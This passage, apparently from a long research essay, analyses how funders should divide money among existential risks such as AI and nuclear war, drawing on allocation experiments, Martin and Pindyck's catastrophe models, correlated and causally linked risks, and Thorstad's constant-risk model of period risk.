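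Neither framing helped. The correlation between the average allocations and the best ones was 0.74 in the original version and 0.52 in both new ones, and the fitted weight on survival fell to 0.34 and 0.40. In the version with the multiplying factors, 59% of participants failed the check, compared with about 34% in the others. The paper also reports a t-test that showed no difference in average allocations between the framings, but the test could not have detected one, because the three shares in a task always add up to 100% and so average a third whatever people do. The lower correlations are better evidence that the framings failed.

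The risks in these tasks were far larger than most estimates of existential risk. Elga and colleagues drew each survival chance and each response between 0.01 and 0.99 and required the two to add up to less than 1. If the draws were uniform, the disasters had an average probability of about two in three, and fewer than one risk in a hundred had a survival chance above 90%. Their selection of the final tasks may have changed these proportions somewhat. If no risk is above 10%, people who ignore baseline survival lose little, as Grilo argued in his exchange with Elga. The experiment shows that people handle products of probabilities badly, but it is weak evidence that real funders neglect the largest existential risks.

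### Do people neglect the worst risk or fixate on it?

Research on business decisions found nearly the opposite bias. *The Worst-First Heuristic* (Lewis, Feiler and Adner, 2022) studied conjunctive risk, in which success requires several uncertain events to happen. Suppose a project needs two independent events with chances of 20% and 40%, so it has an 8% chance of success. Raising the 20% to 35% or the 40% to 70% would have the same effect, bringing the chance of success to 14%. In nine experiments with 3,653 participants, people tended to prefer improving the less likely event.

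In one experiment, participants could improve their chance of a real cash bonus by repeatedly typing the same two letters. They did the work in 59% of cases when it raised the chance of the less likely event, and in 49% when it raised the chance of the more likely event by an equally valuable amount. The preference persisted in another experiment in which raising the chance of the more likely event was the better choice. It was strongest among 67 managers who read about a company developing a self-driving car, 87% of whom chose to improve the component with the lower chance of success. Lewis and colleagues suggest that policymakers with this bias would spend too little on threats that seem less severe but are easier to reduce.

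The two findings are compatible if people understand roughly that the worst risk deserves priority but have little idea how much. In the Tuck School of Business' *Why Managers May Forgo Small Wins*, Feiler says that participants were right to value a percentage point more on the weaker link, but that they applied this logic "like a sledgehammer". Such a crude preference would be too strong when the chances are fairly close together and too weak when they are far apart. The data give this some support. Lewis and colleagues found that the preference for the less likely event shrank as the other improvement became relatively larger, and Elga and colleagues' participants fell furthest short on the risks with the lowest survival chances.

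The tasks also differed in format. In the business experiments, people considered one fixed change at a time or compared two, while Elga and colleagues asked people to divide money. People who divide money among options often drift towards equal shares. A very low survival chance may also make spending feel futile. Lewis and Simmons (2020), in *Prospective Outcome Bias*, found that people pay more to raise a chance of success from 80% to 90% than from 10% to 20%, because they expect to feel better about a decision when success follows it. No experiment has yet distinguished between these explanations.

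Another experiment used much smaller risks. In *People Missallocate Risk-Reduction Investments in Decisions Under Extinction Risk*, participants played for money over 100 rounds, each with an extinction risk of 2.5%, 5% or 10%. Extinction wiped out their bonus and ended their chance to earn more. Before each round, they could spend some of their earnings to reduce that round's risk, and every £0.02 halved it.

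Larger risks justify more investment here because halving them removes more percentage points. Suppose a player has £3 at stake, counting both past and expected future earnings, and each halving costs 2p. Halving a 10% risk saves 15p on average, and the next two halvings save 7.5p and 3.75p. A fourth would save less than 2p, so the player should stop at a risk of 1.25%. The player should therefore spend 6p to halve the 10% risk three times, but only 2p to halve a 2.5% risk once. The actual participants spent too much on small risks and too little on large ones, and they went extinct more often than they would have with the best strategy.

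This error resembles the one Elga and colleagues found, but it occurs at risk levels much closer to published estimates for existential risks. It also suggests that multiplying probabilities is only part of the difficulty, since the case for spending more on a 10% risk is fairly simple. The comparison is limited because participants faced one risk at a time and traded safety against their own earnings instead of dividing a fixed budget.

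People seem to understand what they would lose through extinction. In *Introducing the Extinction Gambling Task* (Maier, Harris and colleagues, 2024), 157 participants chose repeatedly between a safe lottery and a better-paid one with a 5% chance of extinction. Halfway through, participants chose the risky lottery an estimated 47% of the time if extinction only ended their future earnings, and 10% of the time if it also took what they had already won. They were right to take less risk when they had more to lose, but the group that could lose only future earnings was still far from the best strategy.

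### Comparing whole allocations

Advisers usually present projects one at a time, each with its cost and the risk it removes. Based on their results, Elga and colleagues propose that advisers instead present complete ways of spending the budget, each labelled with its effect on the total risk. The decision-maker then only has to compare the totals. Elga and colleagues did not test this proposal, but two of the experiments by Lewis and colleagues tested something close to it.

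In one, participants saw how much each improvement would raise their overall chance of winning. They still did the typing more often for the less likely event, by about five percentage points, so showing the correct total next to a single project did not eliminate the preference. In the other, some of the 840 participants chose which event to improve, for example from 20% to 28% or from 40% to 56%. Others chose between the two resulting lotteries, one with chances of 28% and 40% and one with chances of 20% and 56%. Of the first group, 64% favoured the less likely event, compared with 50% of the second.

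The second result only partly supports the proposal. The two lotteries were equally good, so people choosing at random would also have split 50/50. The experiment shows that comparing complete options removed a bias, but not whether people would have recognised a better option. The bias was also towards the weakest link, whereas Elga and colleagues want to correct a tendency to neglect the weakest link. A direct test would offer policymakers several complete budgets with different totals and check whether they choose better than policymakers who see the projects separately.

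Calculating the totals is the hard part. An adviser who can label each budget correctly already knows the survival chances and how they respond to money, and so could calculate the best division directly. A menu is still useful to a decision-maker with other goals, such as saving lives in disasters that humanity would survive, because it shows how much each alternative lowers the chance of survival compared with the best division. In the running example with equal responses, the table would show a funder with other reasons to support nuclear work that an even split lowers that chance by 0.14 percentage points.

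### Diminishing returns

Elga and colleagues acknowledge that linear returns are unrealistic in most situations. The first grants in a field can fund the most promising projects, which leaves worse ones for later grants. The general rule is then to move money between risks until the last dollar spent on each does the same amount of good. *Designing Independent Variation* (2026), a paper on price experiments, calls this kind of allocation "water-filling" and describes it as the textbook benchmark.

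A simple way to model diminishing returns is to make the effect grow with the square root of spending, so that doubling the effect takes four times the money. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), which models how to divide AI computing power between safety research and other uses, also arrives at a sum of square roots. In the running example, let a share $v$ of the budget go to AI work and the rest to nuclear work. Survival becomes

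$$S = (0.80+0.02\sqrt{v})(0.95+0.02\sqrt{1-v}).$$

Spending the whole budget on one risk still adds two points to the chance of surviving it, as before. But the first dollars are now so effective that both risks should get some money. Setting the proportional gains from the last dollar equal gives

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{v}\,(0.80+0.02\sqrt{v})} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-v}\,(0.95+0.02\sqrt{1-v})}.$$

The small terms in the brackets barely change the split. Without them, $v/(1-v) = (0.95/0.80)^2$, or about 1.41, so AI work gets about 59% of the budget. The exact solution is 58% for AI work and 42% for nuclear work. Under linear returns, with the same numbers, the whole budget went to AI work.

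The allocation is also much less sensitive to the estimates. Raising the nuclear coefficient from 0.02 to 0.024 moves the nuclear share from 42% to about 50%, whereas under linear returns it jumped from zero to 71%. Concentrating the budget on one risk is now a worse mistake than splitting it evenly, the reverse of the linear case. With both coefficients at 0.02, the best division gives a survival probability of 78.50%, and spending everything on AI gives 77.90%. An even split falls short of the best by less than 0.01 percentage points.

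Spreading money evenly may therefore be a good habit in ordinary life, where returns usually diminish. It was still a mistake in the experiment, because Elga and colleagues made the returns linear and told participants how much each project would achieve. They say researchers should repeat the work with policymakers before making stronger recommendations to governments. Policymakers might spread their budgets because they expect diminishing returns, which would look like a bias in an experiment with linear returns.

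How widely a funder should spread its money depends on the funder's size. A small foundation's grants barely change the marginal returns in any field, so it can treat returns as roughly linear. It should give everything to the risk with the lowest ratio, given what others already spend. A government that supplies most of the money in several fields changes the marginal returns as it spends, so it should usually fund all of them.

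## Catastrophes that can be survived or that cause one another

Most nuclear wars don't fit Elga and colleagues' model, in which disasters are independent and each one ends the future. A great many people would die, but humanity would probably survive. The survivors would be poorer and would have to deal with AI in a world damaged by the war. The value of preventing the war therefore depends on how much harm it would do if a second catastrophe also happened, and on whether it would make that second catastrophe more likely.

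Let $D$ be the harm that a nuclear war does if there is no AI catastrophe, and $D'$ the extra harm it does if there is one. If the two are independent and the AI risk is $p$, preventing a war that would otherwise happen saves on average

$$(1-p)D + pD'.$$

If an AI catastrophe kills everyone, the war can do no further harm, so $D'=0$ and preventing the war loses a fraction $p$ of its value, as under the product rule. If the harms add up, $D'=D$ and the AI risk doesn't change the value of preventing the war. $D'$ can also be larger than $D$, because people who have already lost half their income may suffer more from a second loss than they did from the first. In that case, the AI risk makes prevention more valuable.

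### Why a poorer world pays more for safety

The economists Martin and Pindyck (2015) worked out this last case in *Averting Catastrophes*. They measure the value of averting a catastrophe by society's willingness to pay, meaning the largest fraction of its consumption it would give up to eliminate the danger. Consumption is everything people use, such as food, housing and medicine.

Their simplest example has two dates, today and some time in the future. Two catastrophes will certainly happen at the later date unless society averts them, and each would halve consumption. Consumption is 1 today. At the later date it will be 1 if society averts both, 0.5 if it averts one and 0.25 if it averts neither. Welfare at each date is $-1/C$, where $C$ is consumption, so it is −1 at full consumption, −2 at half and −4 at a quarter. The minus signs don't matter because the calculation only compares outcomes.

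If only one of the catastrophes exists, total welfare over the two dates is −3 if it happens and −2 if it doesn't. Giving up a fraction $w$ of consumption at both dates divides welfare by $1-w$, so society would give up at most 33% to avert the catastrophe, the solution of $-2/(1-w) = -3$. If both catastrophes exist, welfare is −5 if both happen and −3 if society averts one. Averting one is then worth 40%, since $-3/(1-w) = -5$. Averting both is worth 60%, since $-2/(1-w) = -5$, which is less than the 80% from adding the two separate values of 40%.

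The second halving destroys a quarter of a unit of consumption, compared with half a unit for the first. But it reduces welfare by two units instead of one, because poorer people value each remaining bit of consumption more. Whether the second halving does more harm than the first depends on relative risk aversion, $\eta$, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. The example uses $\eta = 2$; at $\eta = 1$ both halvings reduce welfare equally, and below 1 the second reduces it less. Martin and Pindyck assume a value above 1 and cite a usual range of 2 to 5 in finance and macroeconomics. In the example, willingness to pay for prevention rises only from 33% to 40%, even though the harm doubles, because giving up consumption to pay for prevention also hurts more in a poorer world.

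Two risk reductions are substitutes here, rather than complements as they are against extinction, because averting one catastrophe makes averting the other less valuable. Suppose that averting each catastrophe costs 35% of consumption. Welfare is −5 if society averts neither, −4.62 if it averts one and −4.73 if it averts both, so it should avert exactly one. It is then in the same position as a society that only ever faced one catastrophe. Averting the remaining catastrophe is worth 33% of consumption, which is less than it costs, so a society that faced only one from the start should not avert it either.

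None of this contradicts the product rule, because the model cannot apply to extinction. In the model, welfare falls without limit as the share of consumption that a catastrophe destroys approaches 100%, and society would give up almost everything to avert even one of the two catastrophes. The standard valuation instead assigns extinction a value of zero, which a second catastrophe cannot lower.

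### Choosing among seven catastrophes

In Martin and Pindyck's full model, catastrophes of several types strike at random and can strike repeatedly. Each one permanently lowers consumption by a random fraction, and consumption otherwise grows at a steady rate. Society can eliminate type $i$ by paying a permanent tax of $\tau_i$ on consumption, and is willing to pay $w_i$. The model restates both in terms of welfare:

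$$B_i = (1-w_i)^{1-\eta} - 1, \qquad K_i = (1-\tau_i)^{1-\eta} - 1.$$

The best set of catastrophes to avert, $S$, is the one that maximises

$$\frac{1+\sum_{i\in S} B_i}{\prod_{i\in S}(1+K_i)}.$$

The benefits $B_i$ add up while the costs multiply, so each project society takes on makes the next one harder to justify. If society is going to avert catastrophe 1 anyway, it should avert catastrophe 2 as well only if $B_2/K_2$ is greater than $1+B_1$. Suppose $\eta = 3$ and society would pay 60% of consumption to avert the first catastrophe alone and 20% to avert the second alone. It would pay only 61.7% to avert both. The second project adds about 4% of the consumption that would remain after paying 60% for the first, so society should reject it if it costs 10%.

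Picking the best project first and then the next best can also go wrong. In another of their examples, with $\eta = 2$, the first of three catastrophes is worth 50% of consumption to avert and costs 33%, while the other two are each worth 37.5% and cost 20%. If society could avert only one, it should choose the first. Averting all three would be better than averting only the first, but the best policy is to avert only the second and third. This happens partly because the projects are all-or-nothing. If society could buy any fraction of a project, then under one simple cost formula it could rank the projects by $B_i/\log(1+K_i)$, and the second and third would rank above the first.

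Martin and Pindyck applied the rule to seven dangers, using rough estimates of how often each strikes, how much damage it does and what it would cost to eliminate. Their slides *Death and Destruction in the Economics of Catastrophes*, presented two years later (Martin and Pindyck, 2017), also give the willingness to pay calculated for each danger as if the other six did not exist.

| Catastrophe | Cost | Worth alone, then with the other six ($\eta=2$) | Worth alone, then with the other six ($\eta=4$) | Avert? |
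|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major pandemic | 2% | 12.5%, 15.9% | 14.5%, 30.9% | Yes |
| Climate catastrophe | 4% | 3.3%, 4.8% | 5.3%, 18.0% | Only if $\eta=4$ |
| Nuclear terrorism | 3% | 6.3%, 8.6% | 3.7%, 14.1% | Yes |
| Bioterrorism | 3% | 3.2%, 4.7% | 1.8%, 7.9% | Only if $\eta=2$ |
| Floods | 2% | 4.3%, 6.1% | 2.2%, 9.6% | Yes |
| Storms | 2% | 3.5%, 5.1% | 1.8%, 8.2% | Only if $\eta=2$ |
| Earthquakes | 1% | 0.8%, 1.1% | 0.4%, 2.0% | No |

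The other dangers raise the value of averting each catastrophe by roughly a quarter to a half at $\eta = 2$, and by much more at $\eta = 4$. The separate values at $\eta = 4$ add up to 91% of consumption, but eliminating all seven dangers together is worth only 44%. Every project in the table is worth more than it costs given the other dangers, but the best policy leaves out two projects at $\eta = 2$ and three at $\eta = 4$. Climate policy moves from rejected to accepted as $\eta$ rises, because a climate catastrophe is unlikely in any given year but would be very severe.

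The inputs are weak, and Martin and Pindyck call them speculative and largely illustrative. For nuclear terrorism, they averaged an estimate implying a 7% yearly chance of an attack with others implying 0.5%. They also left out nuclear war, along with asteroids and other dangers they considered much less likely. The foundation therefore can't use the table to work out what its programme is worth. But the table does suggest that other survivable dangers, such as pandemics and climate change, strengthen the case for preventing a war that humanity would survive.

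### Catastrophes that kill

A pandemic does most of its damage by killing people, but the 2015 model represents deaths only as an equivalent loss of consumption. *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2020) models deaths directly. In this model, one type of catastrophe lowers everyone's consumption, and the other kills a random fraction of the population without changing the survivors' consumption.

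To compare the two, they used the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from what people pay to slightly reduce their risk of dying, or the extra wages they accept for a slightly higher risk. A typical estimate is seven times a person's lifetime consumption. At $\eta = 2$, one death is then as bad as an 88% drop in one person's consumption, and a pandemic that kills 5% of the population is as bad as a 26% drop in everybody's consumption.

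Background risk still raises the value of prevention. In the less severe of the two scenarios, a pandemic strikes every fifty years on average and kills about 4% of the population, and $\eta$ is 3. Society would give up about 10% of its consumption to eliminate pandemics, and about 40% of that amount is due to the background risk of economic crises. Similarly, the risk of pandemics accounts for about 13% of what society would pay to eliminate economic crises.

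The simple rule for choosing projects doesn't work for deadly catastrophes, because they divide people into two groups, the living and the dead, with different levels of consumption. Finding the best policy requires calculating and comparing the welfare from every combination of policies. *Averting Catastrophes that Kill*, an early draft by Pindyck and Martin (2017), suggested that averting a pandemic might crowd out climate policy. The worked example in the 2017 slides pairs a pandemic with nuclear terrorism and shows no crowding out. Martin and Pindyck varied the assumptions ten ways, and each time the best policy included every project worth more than its cost of 5%.

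The later model doesn't extend to extinction either, because it relies on each person having only a small chance of dying in the catastrophe. Martin and Pindyck point out that multiplying the value of a statistical life by the US population gives about $3,000 trillion, almost four times the present value of the country's output over the next forty years. Lowering the value of a life from seven to three times lifetime consumption roughly halves what society would pay to avoid pandemics.

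Economists have described a "dead anyway" effect, in which a person who will probably die soon has little reason to save money and so will pay more for each extra point of survival. A similar effect applies to extinction. Suppose people pay for nuclear safety with money they would otherwise spend after both the nuclear and the AI dangers have passed. A 20% risk of extinction from AI cuts the nuclear programme's expected benefit by a fifth, but it also cuts the expected value of the money by a fifth, because nobody may be left to spend it. The two effects cancel, so the AI risk doesn't change willingness to pay for the programme. They don't cancel if the money has a use that doesn't depend on humanity surviving the century, such as buying bed nets now. The full discount for AI risk then applies.

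### Risks that go together

Independence is the other assumption to relax. For now, every catastrophe is fatal again, as in the running example, where the AI risk $p$ is 20% and the nuclear risk $q$ is 5%. Let $c$ be the chance that both catastrophes would happen if neither could pre-empt the other. The total risk is then $p+q-c$. Eliminating nuclear war leaves only $p$, so it lowers the total risk by

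$$q-c.$$

| How the risks are related | Overlap $c$ | Total risk | Gain from eliminating nuclear risk | Gain from eliminating AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They never coincide | 0% | 25% | 5 points | 20 points |
| They are independent | 1% | 24% | 4 points | 19 points |
| Nuclear catastrophe strikes only where AI catastrophe would too | 5% | 20% | 0 points | 15 points |

The total risk varies only between 20% and 25%, depending on how the two catastrophes are correlated, but the gain from eliminating nuclear war varies between zero and five points. Shulman and Thornley expect any plausible correlation to barely change the total, but such a correlation can still greatly change the value of working on the smaller risk. If the correlation coefficient is 0.2, for example, the chance of both catastrophes happening is 2.7%. The total risk is then 22.3%, compared with 24% if they were independent,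 and the gain from eliminating nuclear war is 2.3 points instead of 4.

The gain from preventing the war depends on how often an AI catastrophe would have followed if the war had not happened. Anyone who simulates the century and stops each run at the first extinction will never see both catastrophes in the same run, and might conclude that the overlap, $c$, is zero. Thorstad's assumption that a biological and a non-biological catastrophe never strike in the same century also sets the overlap to zero, and so gives a biosecurity programme full credit for every point of risk it removes.

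The value of a programme that prevents only some wars depends on how often another catastrophe would happen even without those particular wars. If the foundation prevents one point of war risk, and an AI catastrophe happens anyway in a fraction $a$ of the futures where it prevents a war, survival rises by $1-a$ points. Better safeguards against accidental launches might mostly help in futures where the great powers get along and AI development is fairly careful, while crisis diplomacy might mostly help in futures where governments are also racing to build dangerous AI. Crisis diplomacy would then save fewer futures per war prevented, unless it also slowed the race.

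A common cause of two catastrophes can be a better target than either catastrophe. Suppose the great powers are hostile in half of all futures and cooperate in the other half. The AI risk is 30% under hostility and 10% under cooperation, and the nuclear risk is 9% and 1%. Within each half, the two risks are independent. The averages are still 20% and 5%, but the chance of both catastrophes is now 1.4%, so eliminating nuclear war lowers the total risk by 3.6 points instead of 4. The total risk is 36.3% under hostility and 10.9% under cooperation. An agreement that moved a tenth of all futures from hostility to cooperation would therefore lower the total risk by 2.5 points, more than two-thirds of the reduction from eliminating nuclear war.

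Martin and Pindyck account for related dangers by grouping them into one type of catastrophe. For example, if the same surveillance would stop both nuclear and biological terrorism, one can treat the two as a single type that arrives at their combined rate, with damage that is sometimes nuclear and sometimes biological. This works well for a policy that has several effects, but it doesn't cover a catastrophe that makes another more likely, because in the model an attack this year doesn't change the chance of any later attack.

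### When war makes a later catastrophe more likely

Suppose that a nuclear war ends humanity's future in a fraction $f$ of cases. AI risk is $p_0$ if there is no war and $p_1$ after a war that humanity survives. From here on, $q$ is the risk of any nuclear war and not only of a fatal one. The survival probability is

$$S = (1-q)(1-p_0) + q(1-f)(1-p_1).$$

If a programme prevents $b$ points of war risk, survival rises by

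$$\Delta S = b\,[\,f(1-p_0) + (1-f)(p_1-p_0)\,].$$

The term $f(1-p_0)$ is the direct benefit, the chance that the war would have been fatal times the chance that humanity would otherwise have survived AI. The term $(1-f)(p_1-p_0)$ is the indirect benefit from avoiding the higher AI risk that would follow a war people survive.

As an illustration, if 5% of nuclear wars kill everyone and the rest raise later AI risk from 20% to 30%, preventing one percentage point of war risk adds $0.04 + 0.095 = 0.135$ points of survival. It would add only 0.04 if war did not affect AI risk. Across the 10,000 futures, the programme prevents 100 wars. Five of those would have killed everyone, and humanity survives AI in four of the five. The other 95 would have left survivors with a ten-point higher risk from AI, so preventing them saves humanity in another 9.5 futures on average. About 70% of the programme's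 benefit therefore comes from preventing wars that humanity would have survived.

The link can reverse the answer to the foundation's original question about how the value of nuclear work changes with AI risk. The next table gives the value of preventing one point of war risk at three levels of AI risk, assuming 5% of wars are fatal.

| AI risk without a war | War has no effect on AI risk | War adds 10 points to AI risk | War raises AI risk by half |
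|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.050 points | 0.145 points | 0.054 points |
| 20% | 0.040 points | 0.135 points | 0.135 points |
| 50% | 0.025 points | 0.120 points | 0.263 points |

If a nuclear war would not affect AI risk, the programme is worth half as much when that risk is 50% as when it is 1%. If war adds ten percentage points to the AI risk, the programme's value falls by only about a sixth over the same range. But if war multiplies the AI risk by 1.5, the programme is worth almost five times as much at the higher level. In that case, someone who thinks AI is very dangerous, and that a war would make people handle it worse, has a stronger reason to prevent nuclear war than someone who thinks AI is safe. When 5% of wars are fatal, the value of nuclear work rises with AI risk if a war would multiply that risk by more than about 1.05.

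Ord estimates a 1 in 50 chance that a full-scale nuclear war would be an existential catastrophe, and a 10% risk of one from AI. On these figures, reducing the risk of war by one percentage point directly reduces total existential risk by 0.018 points. The indirect benefit would be just as large if a survivable war raised later AI risk from 10% to about 11.8%. Adding the two benefits could double count some risk, because Ord's estimate for nuclear war might already include some futures in which a weakened civilisation succumbs to a later danger.

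This calculation requires the causal effect of war on AI risk, not just a statistical association between them. Suppose AI risk is 30% in futures with a war and 20% in futures without one, but only because hostility between the great powers raises both risks. Preventing the war would then leave the hostility in place and the AI risk in those futures at 30%. Each percentage point of war risk removed would add 0.035 points to the chance of survival, about a quarter of the 0.135 points it would add if war itself caused the extra AI risk.

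### Collapse and recovery

Some of the 5% of wars counted as fatal in the example might destroy civilisation but leave survivors who never rebuild it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines civilisational collapse as a large and lasting decline in the organisation, technology, economy and institutions that a global civilisation needs. The paper separates how long a collapse lasts from whether people can recover from it, since a collapse that lasts for centuries may still be recoverable. Recovery means regaining the abilities that a viable human civilisation requires, and doesn't require restoring today's institutions.

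Suppose, again for illustration, that out of 1,000 nuclear wars 10 kill everyone and 100 cause a collapse, and that civilisation recovers from 60 of those collapses. Humanity's future then ends in 5% of the wars, made up of the 10 that kill everyone and the 40 that cause a collapse without recovery. The 60% chance of recovery applies only once a collapse has happened. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* says this condition must be stated, and leaving it out would cause a large error here. The chance of a collapse without recovery is 40% for a civilisation that has already collapsed, 4% for one that has just been through a nuclear war, and 0.2% for one that faces a 5% risk of war.

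This split lets us compare preventing wars with preparing for them. If stored seeds and technical manuals raised the chance of recovery from 60% to 80%, only 3% of wars would end humanity's future. With a war risk of 5% and an AI risk of 30% after a war, the chance of survival would rise by 0.07 percentage points, about half the gain from cutting war risk by one point. Preparation and prevention are partial substitutes. With the higher chance of recovery, cutting war risk by one point adds 0.121 points instead of 0.135, and preparation is worth less if war is less likely.

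*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that a recoverable collapse can coexist with another existential catastrophe, such as humans permanently losing control over their future. Estimates of recovery therefore only determine $f$ in the formula, not $p_1$, the risk from AI that the survivors or their descendants would still face.

Simulations of repeated collapse and recovery give limited help with either number. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026) simulated several possible futures for human civilisation and found that even small cuts in the rate of outside hazards could make collapses much rarer. The fraction of technology that survives a collapse had a negligible effect on every measured outcome. This gives some reason to spend on prevention instead of archives, but the result depends on how the simulated civilisations rebuild, and real survivors might need specific knowledge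 that the model doesn't represent. The model also combines asteroids, pandemics, AI and nuclear war into one hazard rate, so it can't show whether a war makes an AI catastrophe more likely.

### The size and sign of the link

Nobody has measured how a nuclear war would change the risk from AI, and there is no past case to study. The evidence consists of loose historical parallels, modelling assumptions and arguments about mechanisms.

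Past disasters have clustered. Martin and Pindyck took their estimates of economic crises from data on 36 countries since 1870, and note that many of the crises in such studies were part of the two world wars or the Great Depression. The Spanish flu, the worst pandemic of the past century, also broke out during the First World War. These cases make it doubtful that disasters are fully independent of one another. But they don't show how often one disaster caused another, and none involved a technology that could itself end humanity's future.

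A nuclear war could plausibly make AI more dangerous. Governments that had just fought one might rush to build military AI and refuse to let rivals inspect it. The war could also destroy the stable institutions that safety research and regulation depend on, and the trust between countries that an international agreement would need. Hunger would make all of this worse. According to research cited in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, the climate effects of a nuclear war could cause a famine affecting more than five billion people.

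The war might also lower the risk from other dangerous technologies, by persuading the survivors to treat them more carefully. Martin and Pindyck's model omits a similar effect of nuclear terrorism. They assume that most of the economic damage from an attack would come from lost trade and from the vast sums that countries would then spend on preventing further attacks. The model counts this spending as a cost but keeps the chance of another attack the same. If the spending worked at all, the first attack would make later ones less likely.

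A large war could also lower the risk by delaying advanced AI, since it could destroy much of the chip factories, data centres and electricity supply that AI needs. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which weighs the benefits of research against the danger of engineered pandemics, models the most extreme case, in which a pandemic kills everyone, or enough people to bring down society completely, and so stops progress towards transformative AI. The paper therefore separates catastrophes that only cause harm in the years when they happen from rarer ones that prevent the transition to a new era. How bad the rarer ones are depends partly on how good that era would have been. The paper assumes that such a pandemic would stop AI progress, which is not evidence that a nuclear war would do the same.

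In the formula, a helpful delay makes $p_1$ smaller than $p_0$. If 5% of wars are fatal and AI risk without a war ($p_0$) is 20%, the direct and indirect effects cancel when AI risk after a survivable war ($p_1$) is 15.8%. If $p_1$ is 15%, reducing the risk of war by one percentage point would lower the survival probability by 0.0075 percentage points. This figure covers only humanity's long-run survival, not the deaths the war would cause. Those deaths are more than enough reason to prevent the war for anyone who cares about people alive today.

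When it is uncertain whether one catastrophe would raise or lower the risk of another, the link can be ignored only if the possible increases and decreases balance on average. This is because the formula is linear in $p_1$, so only the average matters. For example, if a survivable war is equally likely to raise AI risk by ten points or to lower it by five, it raises the risk by 2.5 points on average, and preventing one point of war risk adds about 0.064 points of survival instead of 0.04.

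Delay also doesn't lower the risk by itself. If the survivors rebuild the factories and then develop AI with the same knowledge and incentives as before, $p_1$ equals $p_0$ and the war has only postponed the danger. For the delay to help, people would have to use the extra years to learn how to build AI safely while their country recovered from a nuclear war.

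## Risks that return every century

The product rule for a single period leaves out the risks of later centuries. *High risk, low reward* accounts for them with a simple model that Thorstad takes from Ord and the researcher Tom Adamczewski.

### The constant-risk model

Every century that humanity survives has the same value $v$, and every century carries the same period risk $r$. A century in which humanity goes extinct has no value, and neither does anything after it. Since humanity gets through $N$ centuries with probability $(1-r)^N$, the whole future is worth

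$$V = v\left[(1-r)+(1-r)^2+(1-r)^3+\cdots\right] = \frac{v(1-r)}{r}.$$

If the risk is 20% per century, the future is worth only four times as much as one century, compared with 999 times as much if the risk is 0.1%.

Now suppose a programme cuts this century's risk and leaves every later risk unchanged. If humanity survives the century, it gains the value of that century and then faces the same kind of future again, for a total of $v + v(1-r)/r = v/r$. An absolute cut of $f$ is therefore worth

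$$f\,\frac{v}{r}.$$

A relative cut of $f$ removes $fr$ from the risk, so it is worth $fr \times v/r = fv$.

The risk cancels out of the second result, so halving a 20% risk and halving a 2% risk are each worth half a century of human existence. The first cut is ten times as likely to save humanity, but the future it saves is a tenth as long. Eliminating all of this century's risk is worth only one extra century, and eliminating the risk for $N$ centuries is worth $N$. With ten billion people, a century contains $10^{12}$ years of life, so a relative cut of one trillionth is worth one year of one person's life. Thorstad points out that lifting several people out of poverty might do more good than that.

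A programme that cuts risk by a fixed absolute amount is worth less when the risk is higher. Removing a tenth of a percentage point is worth $0.5v$ if the risk is 0.2%, but only $0.005v$ if it is 20%. People usually argue for work on existential risk by saying that the risk is high, and against it by saying that the risk is low. Thorstad observes that in this model each side's claim supports the other's conclusion. Ord agrees, and says he made much the same point in *The Precipice*. However, Thorstad mentions in a footnote that a lower risk may also be harder to reduce.

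A programme might also cut the risk by a fraction $f$ in every century. The future is then worth $v/((1-f)r) - v$ instead of $v/r - v$, a gain of

$$\frac{f}{1-f}\cdot\frac{v}{r}.$$

At a risk of 20% per century, a permanent 10% cut is worth five-ninths of a century, and a permanent 90% cut is worth 45 centuries. The gain grows without limit as the cut approaches 100%, but Thorstad doubts that any institution founded today will still be lowering risk millions of years from now.

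### Should one count period risk or cumulative risk?

Thorstad first criticizes earlier estimates, including Bostrom's, for describing risk reductions in terms of cumulative risk. For humanity to have even a one in a hundred million chance of lasting a billion years, the risk per century would have to be about two in a million, roughly a hundred thousand times lower than 20%. A tiny change in cumulative risk can therefore require an enormous change in the risk per century, mostly in centuries that nobody alive today controls. Thorstad also describes this as a problem of coordination between generations. If the target is an average risk of one in a million per century and one generation runs a risk of one in ten, about a hundred thousand later generations would have to run no risk to make up for it.

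Commenting on Thorstad's paper on the EA Forum, Ord accepted the arithmetic but denied that Bostrom had made a mistake. He argued that there only has to be some chance that the later risks become very low, even if the programme doesn't lower them itself, because the programme makes it more likely that humanity is still around to benefit. Ord suggested that a one-in-a-million chance would be enough, and said his own estimate was much higher. He also noted that the nautilus family has survived for about 500 million years, so very low extinction rates occur in nature.

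Ord is right that a funder can count the value of later centuries without being able to control them, but the calculation must include the chance that those centuries are safe. If that chance were one in a million, cutting this century's risk by $10^{-8}$ would save about a hundred expected lives in Bostrom's billion-year future, rather than the hundred million he calculated. Period risk is the better unit for describing what a programme does, but the programme's value also depends on the risk in all later periods.

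### When later centuries are worth more

Later centuries may have larger populations and better lives. Thorstad considers two patterns of growth. Under linear growth, the $N$th century is worth $N$ times as much as the first, and cutting this century's risk by a fraction $f$ is worth $fv/r$. Under quadratic growth, the $N$th century is worth $N^2$ times as much, and the same cut is worth $fv(2-r)/r^2$. The table gives the value of a 10% relative cut this century. Without growth, that value would be $0.1v$ at every level of risk.

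| Period risk | Linear growth | Quadratic growth |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $0.5v$ | $4.5v$ |
| 2% | $5v$ | $495v$ |
| 0.2% | $50v$ | $49{,}950v$ |
| 0.02% | $500v$ | about $5{,}000{,}000v$ |

Growth makes any reduction in risk more valuable, but the effect is far larger when the risk is low, because a civilisation facing high risk can expect only a few more centuries in which to grow. Under quadratic growth, the reduction is about 11,000 times as valuable at an assumed risk of 0.2% per century as at 20%. Thorstad concludes that anyone who thinks the risk is 20% per century will struggle to show that reducing it has astronomical value, even with optimistic assumptions about growth.

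This conclusion depends on how soon the growth happens. If every century after this one were worth a million times as much as this one, a relative cut of $f$ at a 20% risk would be worth about $800{,}000fv$. Another of Thorstad's tables also shows this, using an estimate that the Milky Way could support $10^{25}$ lives per century. At a constant 20% risk, the expected number of future lives is still $4\times10^{25}$. The table assumes that the population is that large from the start, which Thorstad calls generous. A civilisation that lasts only four or five centuries could not spread across the galaxy, although it might create enormous numbers of digital minds closer to Earth.

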